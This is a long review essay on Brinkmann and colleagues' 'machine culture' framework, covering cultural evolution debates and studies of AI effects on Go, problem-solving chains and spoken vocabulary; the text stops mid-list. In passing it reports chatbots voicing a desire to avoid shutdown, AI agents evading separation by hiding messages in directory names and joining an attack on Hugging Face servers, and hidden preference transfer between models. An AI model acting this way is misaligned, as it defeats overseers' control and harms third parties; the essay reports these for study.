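# Machine Culture: Brinkmann and colleagues' framework for AI in cultural evolution

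## What is machine culture, and what theory of culture does it rest on?

Machine culture is culture that machines mediate or generate, such as a song that a streaming service recommends or one that a program composes. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) present the idea in *Machine culture* as an extension of cultural evolution, the field that uses concepts from evolutionary biology to study how ideas, skills and customs change over time. They argue that artificial intelligence now affects every process by which culture evolves.

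Brinkmann and colleagues published the paper online in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 20 November 2023. Six of the fifteen authors, including the two corresponding authors, Levin Brinkmann and Iyad Rahwan, worked at the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin. Rahwan, a computer scientist best known for research on the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019 to head the new centre. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development described the centre's subject in *New Director*, its press release on his appointment, as how individuals and societies deal with algorithms that change social life. The other nine authors work in economics, sociology, psychology, human evolutionary biology, evolutionary anthropology and AI research. Two of them, Joseph Henrich of Harvard and Alberto Acerbi of Trento, had already written on whether culture evolves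 in anything like Darwin's sense, a dispute that bears directly on the paper.

The paper is a Perspective, a type of article that argues for a point of view. It contains no new experiment, so any test of the framework has to come from other studies. Brinkmann and colleagues collected published examples, sorted them into a framework and drew up a table of possible effects, which they labelled "tentative conjectures". They also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, draft the conclusion.

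*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses "machine culture" differently, for regularities in language models' outputs that fit no human culture.

### The vocabulary

Brinkmann and colleagues adopt an older definition of culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from others through social transmission. This definition is broad enough to include a recipe, a grammatical rule, a way of tying a knot and a prejudice. A cultural trait is a single item of such information, and it may exist as a thought, a behaviour or an object. People acquire traits by social learning, which is learning influenced by another individual or by something that individual has made. Individual learning is working something out alone by trial and error.

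The words "from others" in the 2023 paper leave room for a person to learn culture from a machine. *Concept 3*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development web page on one of the centre's guiding ideas, defines culture more narrowly, as information acquired from other members of one's own species. Read strictly, that definition would exclude anything a person learns from a chatbot, unless the chatbot is treated as a channel for the people whose writing went into it.

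The framework uses three more terms. Variation is the existence of different cultural traits in a population. Transmission is the passing of a trait from one individual to another, for instance by observation or teaching. Selection is the process by which some traits become more or less common because people adopt them at different rates. Traits can also spread or vanish through drift. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) describes drift as success by pure chance, when people happen to see or pass on some traits more than others. For example, a village might lose a good song only because the two people who knew it happened not to teach it to anyone.

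Brinkmann and colleagues use Europe between 1300 and 1600 as an example. Gunpowder arrived from China and changed how Europeans fought, which added to variation. Gutenberg's printing press changed transmission. During the Renaissance, renewed interest in Classical ideals, such as those of artistic expression, changed selection because people now favoured different works and values. They add that when large shifts like these coincide, culture changes quickly and substantially.

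Whether a cultural change counts as variation or transmission depends on where one draws the boundary. Gunpowder, for example, was already known in China when it reached Europe, so its arrival was variation for Europe alone but transmission for Eurasia as a whole.

### The central claim

Brinkmann and colleagues say that new technologies have always changed culture, but they claim that intelligent machines (a phrase they use interchangeably with "AI systems") transform variation, transmission and selection simultaneously. On their account, this began when search engines and social media feeds started ranking what people see, and it went further when generative programs started producing cultural traits themselves.

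They discuss four kinds of machine:

- Image generators, such as OpenAI's DALL·E, combine concepts found in human pictures and captions into new images, such as an armchair in the shape of an avocado.
- Game-playing systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method of repeated trial and error with a score as feedback, can find strategies that no human taught them, as AlphaGo did in the board game Go.
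- Language models, which produce text after training on enormous amounts of human writing, pass on cultural knowledge to the people who consult them.
- Recommender systems choose or rank the items and people that a user sees, and so influence what and from whom the user learns.

Brinkmann and colleagues say that recommender systems add no variation in cultural traits. So "all three at once" holds for intelligent machines as a group but need not hold for an individual machine. They partly address this by noting that the technologies are merging. Reinforcement learning already improves generative models, and generative models also recommend changes to the ideas they produce.

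The contrast with older technology also seems to be one of degree. The historical illustration ties the printing press to transmission alone, but printers also select which books to print. No press ever wrote a book, however, so the clearest difference between AI and its predecessors is that AI also produces variation, and that the same family of machines handles transmission and selection too. Researchers still cite the claim in its original form. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), for instance, repeats it almost unchanged three years later.

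### Is culture Darwinian?

Brinkmann and colleagues call variation, transmission and selection "Darwinian properties" of culture. In the 1970s and 1980s, two pairs of researchers, Luigi Cavalli-Sforza with Marcus Feldman and Robert Boyd with Peter Richerson, had already adapted the mathematics of population genetics to culture. In their models, people learn from peers and strangers as well as from parents, and may prefer to copy the majority or the prestigious. Acerbi and Mesoudi give baby names as an example of where this approach works well. Parents choose from a pool of existing names and copy the chosen name exactly, and over the years some names become more common while others become rarer.

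The psychologist Liane Gabora (2013), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change*, accepts that culture evolves but denies that it does so by natural selection or anything equivalent. She starts from the problem Darwin solved, which was how a species accumulates change when offspring do not inherit what their parents acquire during life, such as a learned skill or a lost tail. Darwin's answer was that inherited differences spread when their bearers leave more offspring. This process is slow, and it matters only because the much faster changes of a single lifetime disappear with each generation. In culture, acquired changes can persist. Once somebody had thought of putting a handle on a cup, cups could have handles from then on. People rework ideas strategically, to suit a purpose or a taste, and pass on the reworked version. Gabora concludes that such changes accumulate fast enough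 to overwhelm the effect of selection among variants.

Gabora adds that natural selection explains a change only if the variants arise at random, or close enough to random for a random distribution to approximate them. If inventors already aim at what is likely to work, their aim gives the change its direction. *How Does Culture Evolve?* (2024) restates this condition. She proposes that culture evolves instead through "communal exchange", a looser process by which, on some accounts, the earliest life evolved before there was a genetic code to copy.

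Defenders of the standard approach answer that the variation selection needs does not have to be random. Two commentators on Gabora's article, Madsen and Lipo, objected that she uses a non-standard account of selection and adds unnecessary conditions to it. Gabora (2013), in *Reply to Commentaries on An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change*, answered that she had made the shielding of inherited information a requirement only for evolution through natural selection, not for evolution in general.

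Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "selection". Brinkmann and colleagues define it only as people adopting some traits more than others, and by that definition culture has selection regardless of where the variants came from. Gabora's remaining point is that where people are good at inventing on purpose, a study of adoption rates alone would miss much of the causal explanation.

### Copying or rebuilding

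Cultural attraction theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber began, emphasizes transmission. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a student taking notes who uses prior knowledge to correct a lecturer's spelling mistake instead of copying it. Likewise, a child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but has to infer its meaning from examples. If most people change a trait in the same direction when they reconstruct it, versions of it converge on certain forms, called attractors. The standard example is the story of Cinderella. Hardly anyone retells it word for word, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep turning up, perhaps because they are easy to remember.

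Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, uses an analogy to explain why faithful copying can be an illusion. A faulty photocopier makes every copy a little darker than the original. If each copy is used as the next original, the page eventually turns black, and every copy after that is perfect. Someone who saw only those later copies would think the machine worked. Traditions may likewise look well copied because they have already taken the shape that human minds give to things.

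Acerbi and Mesoudi compare two processes from Boyd and Richerson's models that lead to different predictions. In content bias, people survey the available traits and adopt the ones they prefer, without altering them. Its strength depends on how much variety there is. In guided variation, each person modifies a trait in a favoured direction and then passes it on. This needs no variety, and the population soon converges if everyone modifies the trait in the same direction. Acerbi and Mesoudi consider attraction, in its narrow sense, to be the same as guided variation. Morin disagrees, because guided variation separates individual learning from social learning, whereas in attraction the same mental processes preserve one story and distort another.

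Researchers have disagreed about whether selective copying or attraction determines the outcome when both operate. Henrich and Boyd built a model in which people's beliefs about the moon drift towards one of two attractors, that it has intentions or that it is a big rock. If people are even slightly more likely to copy those who hold one of these views, that view takes over, however strongly the other attracts. Claidière and Sperber replied that this result depends on two assumptions, that the favoured belief sits exactly on an attractor and that nobody ever escapes an attractor's pull. Without these assumptions, both processes shape the outcome. Acerbi and Mesoudi found this reply more convincing, though they thought models alone could not settle the matter.

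Few experiments compare the two processes directly. In one that Acerbi and Mesoudi discuss, Eriksson and Coultas passed stories along chains of participants. When participants retold the stories from memory, disgusting details survived better than bland ones. When participants could only choose which stories to read and pass on unaltered, disgusting stories again did better, and the bland material had vanished by the end of the chains. Both processes therefore favoured the same content, though selection apparently had the stronger effect. This is only one study of one emotion, which is too little evidence to generalise from.

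Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, then asked whether rebuilding alone could keep a culture stable. Their simulation scatters items (100 in the basic versions) over a square, where an item's position represents its features. At each step a new set of items replaces the old one, and each new item is based on an old one. To model selection, the program draws two old items and uses the one nearer the centre. To model rebuilding, it draws one old item at random and places the new one between 0 and 2*d* away from it, in a direction that tends towards the centre, where *d* is the old item's distance from the centre. An item near the centre is therefore rebuilt almost unchanged, like Morin's black page.

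Rebuilding alone produced a stable population, so stability does not require faithful copying or selection, though they can also produce it. Acerbi and colleagues also found that the two routes produce different population-level patterns, which researchers could in principle use to tell them apart. The model shows that rebuilding can logically produce stability, but because its rule already leans towards the centre, it cannot show how often real traditions work this way.

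### How far the paper's reply goes

Brinkmann and colleagues address this only briefly. They acknowledge a continuing debate over how far to take the analogy with genes, citing Morin as well as Acerbi and Mesoudi. They then say that researchers generally agree that culture shows variation, transmission and selection, and that these properties can be useful for analysis even if they don't come from distinct processes in human minds.

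"General agreement" is a little strong, since Gabora rejects selectionist accounts of culture and Claidière and colleagues treat selection as a special case of attraction. But the rest of the reply is a good answer to Gabora, because the paper's glossary counts guided exploration and recombination among the sources of variation, so the framework doesn't require variants to arise at random. The reply also fits the direction of the field. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, treats selection and biased transformation as different dynamics of cultural evolution, and *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on language change, cites attractors and machine culture as parts of one body of research.

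The reply is weaker against attraction theory, because whether a change counts as selection or transformation depends on the unit one chooses, and no single choice is correct. Acerbi and Mesoudi show this with an experiment in which people passed on several stories at once. Stories about social matters survived and the others mostly disappeared. This is selection among unaltered traits if each story is a trait, but transformation if the trait is a person's whole stock of stories.

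Brinkmann and colleagues' three headings do not separate selection from attraction. This matters little for listing the ways machines might affect culture, since one effect can appear under two headings, but it matters a good deal for explaining a change. Suppose that millions of people let a chatbot polish their letters and the letters grow alike. The chatbot may have offered several versions and people kept choosing the same kind, which is selection. Or it may have nudged every letter in the same direction, which is attraction with a machine reconstructing the text. The framework allows for attraction, as Brinkmann and colleagues note that biases grow stronger through repeated transmission, but it does not distinguish the two explanations. The remedies would also differ, because writers could keep the letters varied by choosing differently in the first case, while the chatbot itself would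 have to change in the second.

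## How are machines said to generate, transmit and select culture?

Brinkmann and colleagues list fourteen conjectures in a table, each pairing something machines can do with a possible effect on culture. Four concern variation, four transmission and six selection. Three include opposite outcomes: machines might help or crowd out human creativity, amplify or reduce existing biases, and hinder or encourage chance encounters between people. No observation could refute these three, so they work better as research questions than as predictions.

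### Variation

Machines can try far more things than people can. Thomas Edison tested over 6,000 materials for the filament of his light bulb, whereas AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Because people can't gather experience that quickly, they usually start from solutions that earlier generations worked out, which narrows what they explore. Machines that start from nothing don't have this limit, so Brinkmann and colleagues expect some of their solutions to be alien to any human culture. They expect this less of language models, which mainly learn to reproduce what people have written.

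A related conjecture is that neural networks may lead to solutions that even a large group of people would never find, because they can guide the search with more complex models. Searching well requires some idea of which attempts are promising. Mesoamerican skywatchers, for example, worked out their own model of the movements of the heavens and used it to time their planting. A neural network fits a model to data, and that model can be more complicated than anything a person could devise, as with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

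Machines can also recombine what people already know. The avocado armchair combined two familiar objects, but a model trained on many languages and disciplines could combine ideas from communities that never read each other's work. It is an open question whether this can go beyond human culture, because the ideas being combined still come from people. Brinkmann and colleagues point to an art program designed to avoid established styles, whose pictures people rated as more creative than prestigious contemporary works. The researchers suggest that a similar method could find scientific hypotheses that scientists would overlook. However, such a program still needs information about established styles to avoid them, so its novelty depends indirectly on human culture.

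The last of the four conjectures about variation concerns creativity, and several outcomes have historical precedents. Digital cameras let amateurs take good photographs. Visual effects created new professions and made film crews larger. But farming left people with less reason to hunt.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* treats the question mathematically. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) distinguishes AI that complements human effort from AI that replaces it, and takes a model by Joseph Henrich as its base. In Henrich's model, *N* people all try to copy the most skilled person among them. The typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies also vary, with a spread β, so now and then a learner surpasses the teacher. The average skill of the population changes in each generation by about

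−α + β(0.58 + ln *N*).

A machine can improve skill by helping people copy accurately, which lowers α, or harm it by making everyone's attempts alike, which lowers β. With 1,000 people the bracket is about 7.5, so offsetting any cut in β takes a cut in α 7.5 times as large. Halving the number of people only reduces the bracket to 6.8. If the model is right, losing many human creators is less of a risk to culture than losing the variety among those who remain.

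The 2026 paper treats AI's influence on accuracy and variance as fixed and assumes a single general AI system. It also leaves out the possibility that people with AI complete rounds of learning faster, which might bring culture to a high level before progress stalls.

### Transmission

Brinkmann and colleagues expect chatbots to make the accidental loss of cultural traits rarer because, unlike books, chatbots can answer questions about the knowledge they preserve. They rely on earlier findings that culture is more stable when more people share it and that learners lose less when somebody teaches them than when they only watch. People have already used language models to help revive dying languages and to imitate historical figures. The conjecture covers only documented knowledge, so a chatbot offers little help with a dance that nobody recorded.

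Thin documentation can also reverse the effect. Language models poorly represent languages and communities for which they have little training data, and a speaker who lets a chatbot correct a text may lose part of what made it distinctive. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, give a reason to expect this. Developers build large models to work well on average, so the models are most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare ones. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, two of the four authors, add in the Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 essay *AI as Social Technology* that a model may give no sign that a situation is unfamiliar. A revival project with carefully chosen data and an everyday editing tool could therefore have opposite effects on the same language. This argument is based on how the models work, and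 measuring what a language actually lost would provide stronger evidence.

Chatbots also pass on biases. Many language models associate nurses with women and doctors with men, and can carry this bias into any text they revise. Users can counteract this to some extent, for instance by prompting the model with a wide range of personas. Machines may also have biases that people lack, because their computing limits and surroundings are different. This mismatch makes information more likely to be lost between human and machine. But Brinkmann and colleagues also see an advantage in it, because machines might preserve some artefacts that people would forget, so a mixed society could maintain more of them than people could alone.

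Brinkmann and colleagues also conjecture that raw data may partly replace theories in cultural transmission. People cannot memorise a million measurements, so scientists compress them into a rule that a student can learn. Machines can process the measurements directly. Where only prediction matters, scientists might focus more on collecting data for the next model and less on refining and teaching theories. Brinkmann and colleagues still expect theories to matter for human understanding.

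The word "uncompressed" may be misleading here, though. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi describe modern AI systems as "coarse-grainings", or simplified summaries that discard most of the detail. On that view, scientists who give their data to a model still end up with a compressed version, but it is stored in a network that few people can read rather than in a theory that people can teach and criticise.

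### Selection

Brinkmann and colleagues divide selection into three levels: machines select what people learn and whom they learn from, people select how machines behave, and humans and machines compete with each other.

At the first level, recommender systems often resemble the rules people use to decide what to copy. Content filtering compares the features of items, so a customer who buys running shoes sees other running gear. Collaborative filtering compares people, so if two users like the same films and music, the system may offer one of them a book the other enjoyed, without using any information about the book itself. Ranking by popularity automates the rule of following the majority. Other systems suggest contacts, such as the "who to follow" feature on X (formerly Twitter), which disproportionately benefited users who were already the most popular.

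Most of these systems serve companies that profit from attention. They tend to promote what people already agree with and what people find hard to ignore, such as threats, disgust and moral outrage. Disgust also did well in Eriksson and Coultas's chain experiments, which involved no algorithm, so ranking systems seem to strengthen an existing human preference. They can then affect human learning, since someone who sees a lot of outrage may conclude that it is normal and expected. It is uncertain how much of this to blame on algorithms, and Brinkmann and colleagues note that research on "filter bubbles" now gives more weight to users' own choices. The same tools can also promote posts that people on opposite sides find reasonable.

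People also select among machine behaviours. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model produces several answers, human raters pick the ones they prefer, and further training makes similar answers more likely. This can make a model more helpful and honest, but raters also reward things nobody intended. Brinkmann and colleagues cite chatbots that came to express stronger political views or a greater desire to avoid being shut down. They also conjecture that feedback could favour highly believable myths, since people like stories that match their intuitions.

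Farrell and colleagues put the number of raters in the tens of thousands, which is small compared with the public that uses the models. If the raters are unrepresentative, their preferences still spread. Users also select among models in the market, choosing those that are cheap, pleasant or useful. This may produce many appealing apps, only some of which are good for their users. People also influence later models when they decide which machine-written texts to publish, because those texts become training data. Brinkmann and colleagues think this human filter may help prevent model collapse, but they also conjecture that selection among machine-made content could become the main driver of cultural evolution.

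Where humans and machines compete, Brinkmann and colleagues expect them to specialise. People still run for sport despite having cars, and they may likewise keep writing poetry for pleasure when machines write it well. In some niches, people value something partly because a human made it. Readers have judged machine-written messages more empathic than human ones, but they may feel differently once they learn that a machine wrote them, because empathy takes a person some effort, which shows that the person cares.

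### Do the three headings hold?

The framework's claim that recommender systems add no variation is its hardest to defend. Brinkmann and colleagues themselves say that creators anticipate what will get the widest distribution, and their table lists clickbait as an example under selection. A musician who shortens a song's introduction so that an algorithm will rank it higher has made a different song, so the algorithm has affected variation. The claim holds if it is limited to direct effects, since the system composes nothing, but then the table leaves out some of the most important consequences of ranking.

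RLHF also combines selection and generation. Raters select among finished answers, and training then changes the model so that its next answers lean in the preferred direction. This second step is closer to what Acerbi and Mesoudi call guided variation. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) treats selection and transformation together. On its account, what people have already learned filters what they learn next, and both recommenders and generative models now take part in this filtering and recombining.

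A calculation with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters in practice. Suppose 10% of a population holds some trait, and everybody in the next generation chooses one person to copy. A recommender makes holders of the trait twice as likely to be chosen, a fifth of the copies fail, and a chatbot then teaches the trait to 5% of those who lack it.

| Step | Calculation | Share with the trait |
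|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10% |
| Recommender doubles the weight | 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9) | 18.2% |
| A fifth of copies fail | 0.182 × 0.8 | 14.5% |
| Chatbot teaches 5% of the rest | 0.145 + 0.05 × 0.855 | 18.8% |

With neither machine, the share would fall to 8%. A recommender alone could also produce the 18.8% share by multiplying the weight by 2.77, and a chatbot alone could produce it by teaching the trait to 11.76% of those without it. So someone who measured only the final share could not tell selection by a recommender from transmission by a chatbot. Brinkmann and colleagues make the general point that a trait's prevalence can depend both on selection and on how faithfully people copy it.

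The two explanations predict different results when the trait is rare. If only 1% of people hold it at the start, the stronger recommender raises the share to 2.2%, whereas the chatbot raises it to 12.5%. The chatbot has a larger effect because it can supply the trait itself, while a recommender can only spread what is already in circulation. Content bias and guided variation differ in the same way. A researcher could therefore better distinguish the two machines by tracking uncommon traits or recording where each person learned them.

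### Agents or technologies?

Farrell and colleagues compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They argue that this kind of comparison describes the models better than the common view of them as intelligent agents. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model condenses a huge body of text. On this view, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind, and calls language models a new form of information retrieval.

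Farrell and colleagues set a fairly demanding standard for agency: an agent must perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do this one day, but in March 2025 they considered all existing systems far from it. In May 2026 Farrell and Shalizi still called it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

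This objection does not undermine most of the fourteen conjectures. A ranking algorithm can make outrage more common, and a chatbot can make a minority language less varied, even if neither has goals. Selection by raters and buyers requires agency only in the humans. Even competition for niches does not require machines to have agency, as the example of cars and running shows. Farrell and colleagues themselves cite the machine culture paper in support of research across disciplines.

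The conjectures about invention are more open to objection. If a language model only reorganises what people wrote, "culture generated by machines" is partly a misleading name for culture that many people generated together. This objection is weaker for AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, although people chose its goal. Agency also matters for responsibility, because people can blame an agent for what it spreads but must look to the makers and users of a technology.

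Some later authors have read more agency into the framework than it contains. Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026) cites it for the claim that AI systems can act as autonomous agents that produce, select and transmit culture, and argues from there that AI could entirely replace human participation in culture. Brinkmann and colleagues write more cautiously of "(semi-)autonomous creativity". Han, Leibo and colleagues, including Rahwan, call AI an active participant in culture in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) because a model's biases affect which ideas get emphasis, but a technology without goals can do that too. After coauthoring the 2025 objection, James Evans wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* with two colleagues. It keeps the phrase "cultural and social technology" but also describes a model as a new actor that rewrites culture.

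Events in 2026 have made it harder to claim that AI systems are far from agency. In July, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during an evaluation found they could leave each other messages in directory names. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) then studied such behaviour under controlled conditions.

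The researchers gave each of five copies of the same model eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could test a limited number of inputs per function and had to write code that predicted the outputs for new ones. The prompt mentioned a shared message board but did not tell the agents to use it or to cooperate. When all agents had the same functions and eight tests per function, copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, while three of the four Anthropic models posted none. Google's Argon 4 gained the most from the board. Its average score rose from 0.629 to 0.943, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a program that always answers zero gets 0.5. In the run the researchers examined closely, Argon's agents asked one another to hold back their tests until they had a joint plan.

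Eichhorn and colleagues also varied the conditions for five of the models. Four of them communicated, and these posted more when their tasks overlapped, as theories of human social learning predict. Two of the four posted most when tests were scarce, but the other two posted most when the number of tests was intermediate. The researchers also replaced the board with a shared folder that the prompt did not mention. Some agents answered a note they had been left there, but none tried to make contact when the folder was empty.

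These agents act on their surroundings, build models and revise them with evidence, so they meet much of what Farrell and colleagues ask for. The prompt supplied their objective, so they did not design their own goals. The results also fit the framework's definition of transmission, if a model that learns from an identical copy of itself is learning from "another individual". They are not cultural evolution, because each run started afresh and nothing could accumulate.

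None of the fourteen conjectures covers machines that teach one another while they work. The closest one concerns training on machine-made content, where transmission can happen without any agency. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which one model passed a preference to a second model that trained only on the first model's outputs, such as sequences of numbers. This happened even after the researchers had filtered out everything that referred to the preference.

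## Have machines been shown to change human culture?

Four studies test whether people have picked up cultural traits from machines. One uses records of professional Go games, two are laboratory experiments with successive generations of learners, and one measures how people speak.

### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with moves that broke long-standing traditions of play. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined how professional players changed afterwards. They used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. KataGo estimates the chance of winning after the player's move and after the move it would have made. The quality of the player's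 move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player scores 97.

By this measure, professionals hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, and then improved substantially. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence different from every earlier game in the collection. That move should come later as the collection grows, because more openings have already appeared. It did so until superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017, and then it abruptly came earlier.

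Novel moves also improved more than ordinary ones. Before those programs arrived, the move that broke with precedent was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11. This nearly closed the gap, leaving novel moves 0.09 points behind.

Players might simply have memorised what the programs do, and Shin and colleagues tested this in five ways:

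- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves had improved too.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence no longer helps. These improved as well.
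- They counted only the novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. These also came earlier in the game than before.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the collection and dated them just before 2016, so that a copied opening would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty barely changed.

These tests make it unlikely that exact copying explains the whole change. They do less to rule out looser copying, because a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be its second choice or another program's first choice.

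The evidence is also observational. Professionals all gained access to strong programs at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and any other change in professional Go around 2016 would affect the same data. Play had barely changed in the previous 66 years, so the timing makes AI the most likely cause. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI improved play by encouraging novelty or in some other way. Players still have the programs to train with, so we can't tell from their games whether the improvement would last without AI.

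### Do machine discoveries outlast the machine?

In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) tested this with 177 participants and 1,600 transmission chains of eight players each. A player had 15 seconds to choose eight moves through a network of six nodes, each of which gained or lost between 20 and 140 points. Before choosing, the player watched the previous player's route through the same network and saw its score.

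People tend to give up on a route once they see a large loss on it, even if larger gains follow. The researchers selected 400 networks where this habit helps and 400 where it hurts, and ran two chains on each. In one chain of each pair, the second player was an algorithm. It readily explored routes with large losses, but the researchers tuned it to score about as well as a person overall. They did not tell participants whether the previous player was a human or a program.

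On the networks where the human habit lowers scores, the player immediately after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than players with no algorithm before them. That is a sizeable gain compared with the roughly 4 points that each new player added in a human-only chain. The next player gained about 13 points, which could be chance, and later players gained nothing. The researchers found no clear evidence that the effect differed on the other networks.

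Players copied more from high-scoring routes, but at equal scores they copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from a person. They didn't know who had made a route, so they must have reacted to the route itself. Players in the human-only chains also copied less from routes with large losses. This is content bias, and here it made players less likely to copy the better solution.

However, a single early advantage had to disappear eventually in this design, because each player saw only one predecessor and sometimes failed to copy. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the human bias sped up the loss. In their simulation, gains could last when algorithms appeared throughout the chain.

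A second experiment, reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), had an almost entirely different design. It placed 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines.

Players made ten moves through a network but could see only one step ahead. Someone who always avoids losses can at best gain 200 points ten times, which makes 2,000. Someone who accepts three losses of 50 reaches a part of the network where every move gains 400, so the best total is

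7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

The machines found this strategy by reinforcement learning, practising on 1,000 networks in about five minutes. The people in the first generation had time for six networks. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines. They watched and repeated that player's routes, tried the same networks themselves, and then solved new ones for the next generation to watch.

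In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person in the next generation learned the machines' strategy, and in nine of them people kept it to the end. Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy, and four others then learned it. About 87% of all learners chose the highest-scoring player available. By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations had learned from a machine, directly or through other people.

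About 40% of the learners in mixed populations also described the strategy in writing, compared with 2% in the other populations. Every network was new to them, so they had learned a general rule and not just a route.

Nine out of 15 is a generous measure of survival, because Brinkmann and colleagues counted a generation as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points. The mixed populations' lead in average score fell from 405 points in the generation that learned from the machines to 229 points three generations later. By then, their average player scored about 1,815, so many people either hadn't learned the strategy or couldn't carry it out reliably.

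### Three conditions for lasting uptake

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's strategy changes human culture permanently only if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better. They explored these conditions in a simulation with 20 generations of 20 agents each, with five machines among the agents at the start.

A calculation with the simulation's settings shows why the amount of searching matters. Suppose that one in a thousand attempts at the counterintuitive option finds the better strategy. A human agent makes ten attempts, each with only a 1% chance of exploring that option. Across 20 generations, or 400 agents, the chance that any of them finds the strategy is only about 4%. A machine agent that divides 100,000 attempts evenly between the two options is practically certain to find it.

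In the simulation, the strategy disappeared when agents often failed to pass it on or could not tell which of their predecessors had done well. Choosing good teachers mattered less when machines were present in every generation, which is closer to the situation of Go players.

The range between too easy and too hard seems to be narrow. The researchers needed ten rounds of pilot studies to find a suitable task. In the first round, people could not repeat the strategy even after watching it. A later, simpler task let most people learn it, but some then found it without help. The final version hid the network beyond the next step and left out the networks on which the strategy gave no advantage. The experiment therefore shows that lasting uptake is possible, but provides little evidence of how often real discoveries meet the conditions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press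 release, *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), goes further and refers to the beginning of an age of machine culture.

It is tempting to conclude from the two experiments that the three conditions explain why the gain faded in 2022 and often lasted in 2026. But the designs differ in at least four ways:

| | 2022 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whom players learned from | The one player before them | One of five, chosen by score |
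| Machines | One, in second place | Three of eight in the first generation |
| Machine's advantage | Small, as the algorithm was tuned to human level | Up to 650 points |
| What players could learn | A route through one network | A rule for new networks |

Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so the results don't isolate a single cause. Some separate evidence suggests that the choice of teacher matters. In an experiment described in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), 3,450 people sorted hidden sequences of numbers and passed their methods down 12 generations. Complex methods persisted when people could choose whom to learn from, but often died out when they could not.

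### Words from ChatGPT

The speech study concerns word choice, a trait that people can adopt without any effort. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words that ChatGPT favours. The 2025 version covers 740,249 hours of academic talks and podcasts, and reports an abrupt rise in words such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous" after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A 2026 revision enlarges the podcast collection to 824,634 episodes and adds an experiment.

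To identify the words ChatGPT favours, Yakura and colleagues had OpenAI's models edit texts written by people and compared the vocabulary before and after. They then estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT, using a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words whose use had followed almost the same path over the six years before ChatGPT's release. They built it from words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and excluded close synonyms. The estimated effect is the gap between the favoured word's use and this average after the release.

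As a check, they repeated the procedure with each of 100 comparison words in place of the favoured one. In the academic talks, "delve" departed from its average more strongly than any of these words did from theirs, relative to how well each average had fitted before.

Several other explanations are possible:

- *Speakers may have read out text that ChatGPT wrote.* This is a serious problem for academic talks. For the podcasts, the researchers kept only episodes with real exchanges between speakers, and used a program trained on human ratings to remove those that sounded scripted.
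- *The transcription software may have changed.* YouTube's own transcripts show a suspicious jump in "um" around May 2020, so the researchers transcribed everything again with one model.
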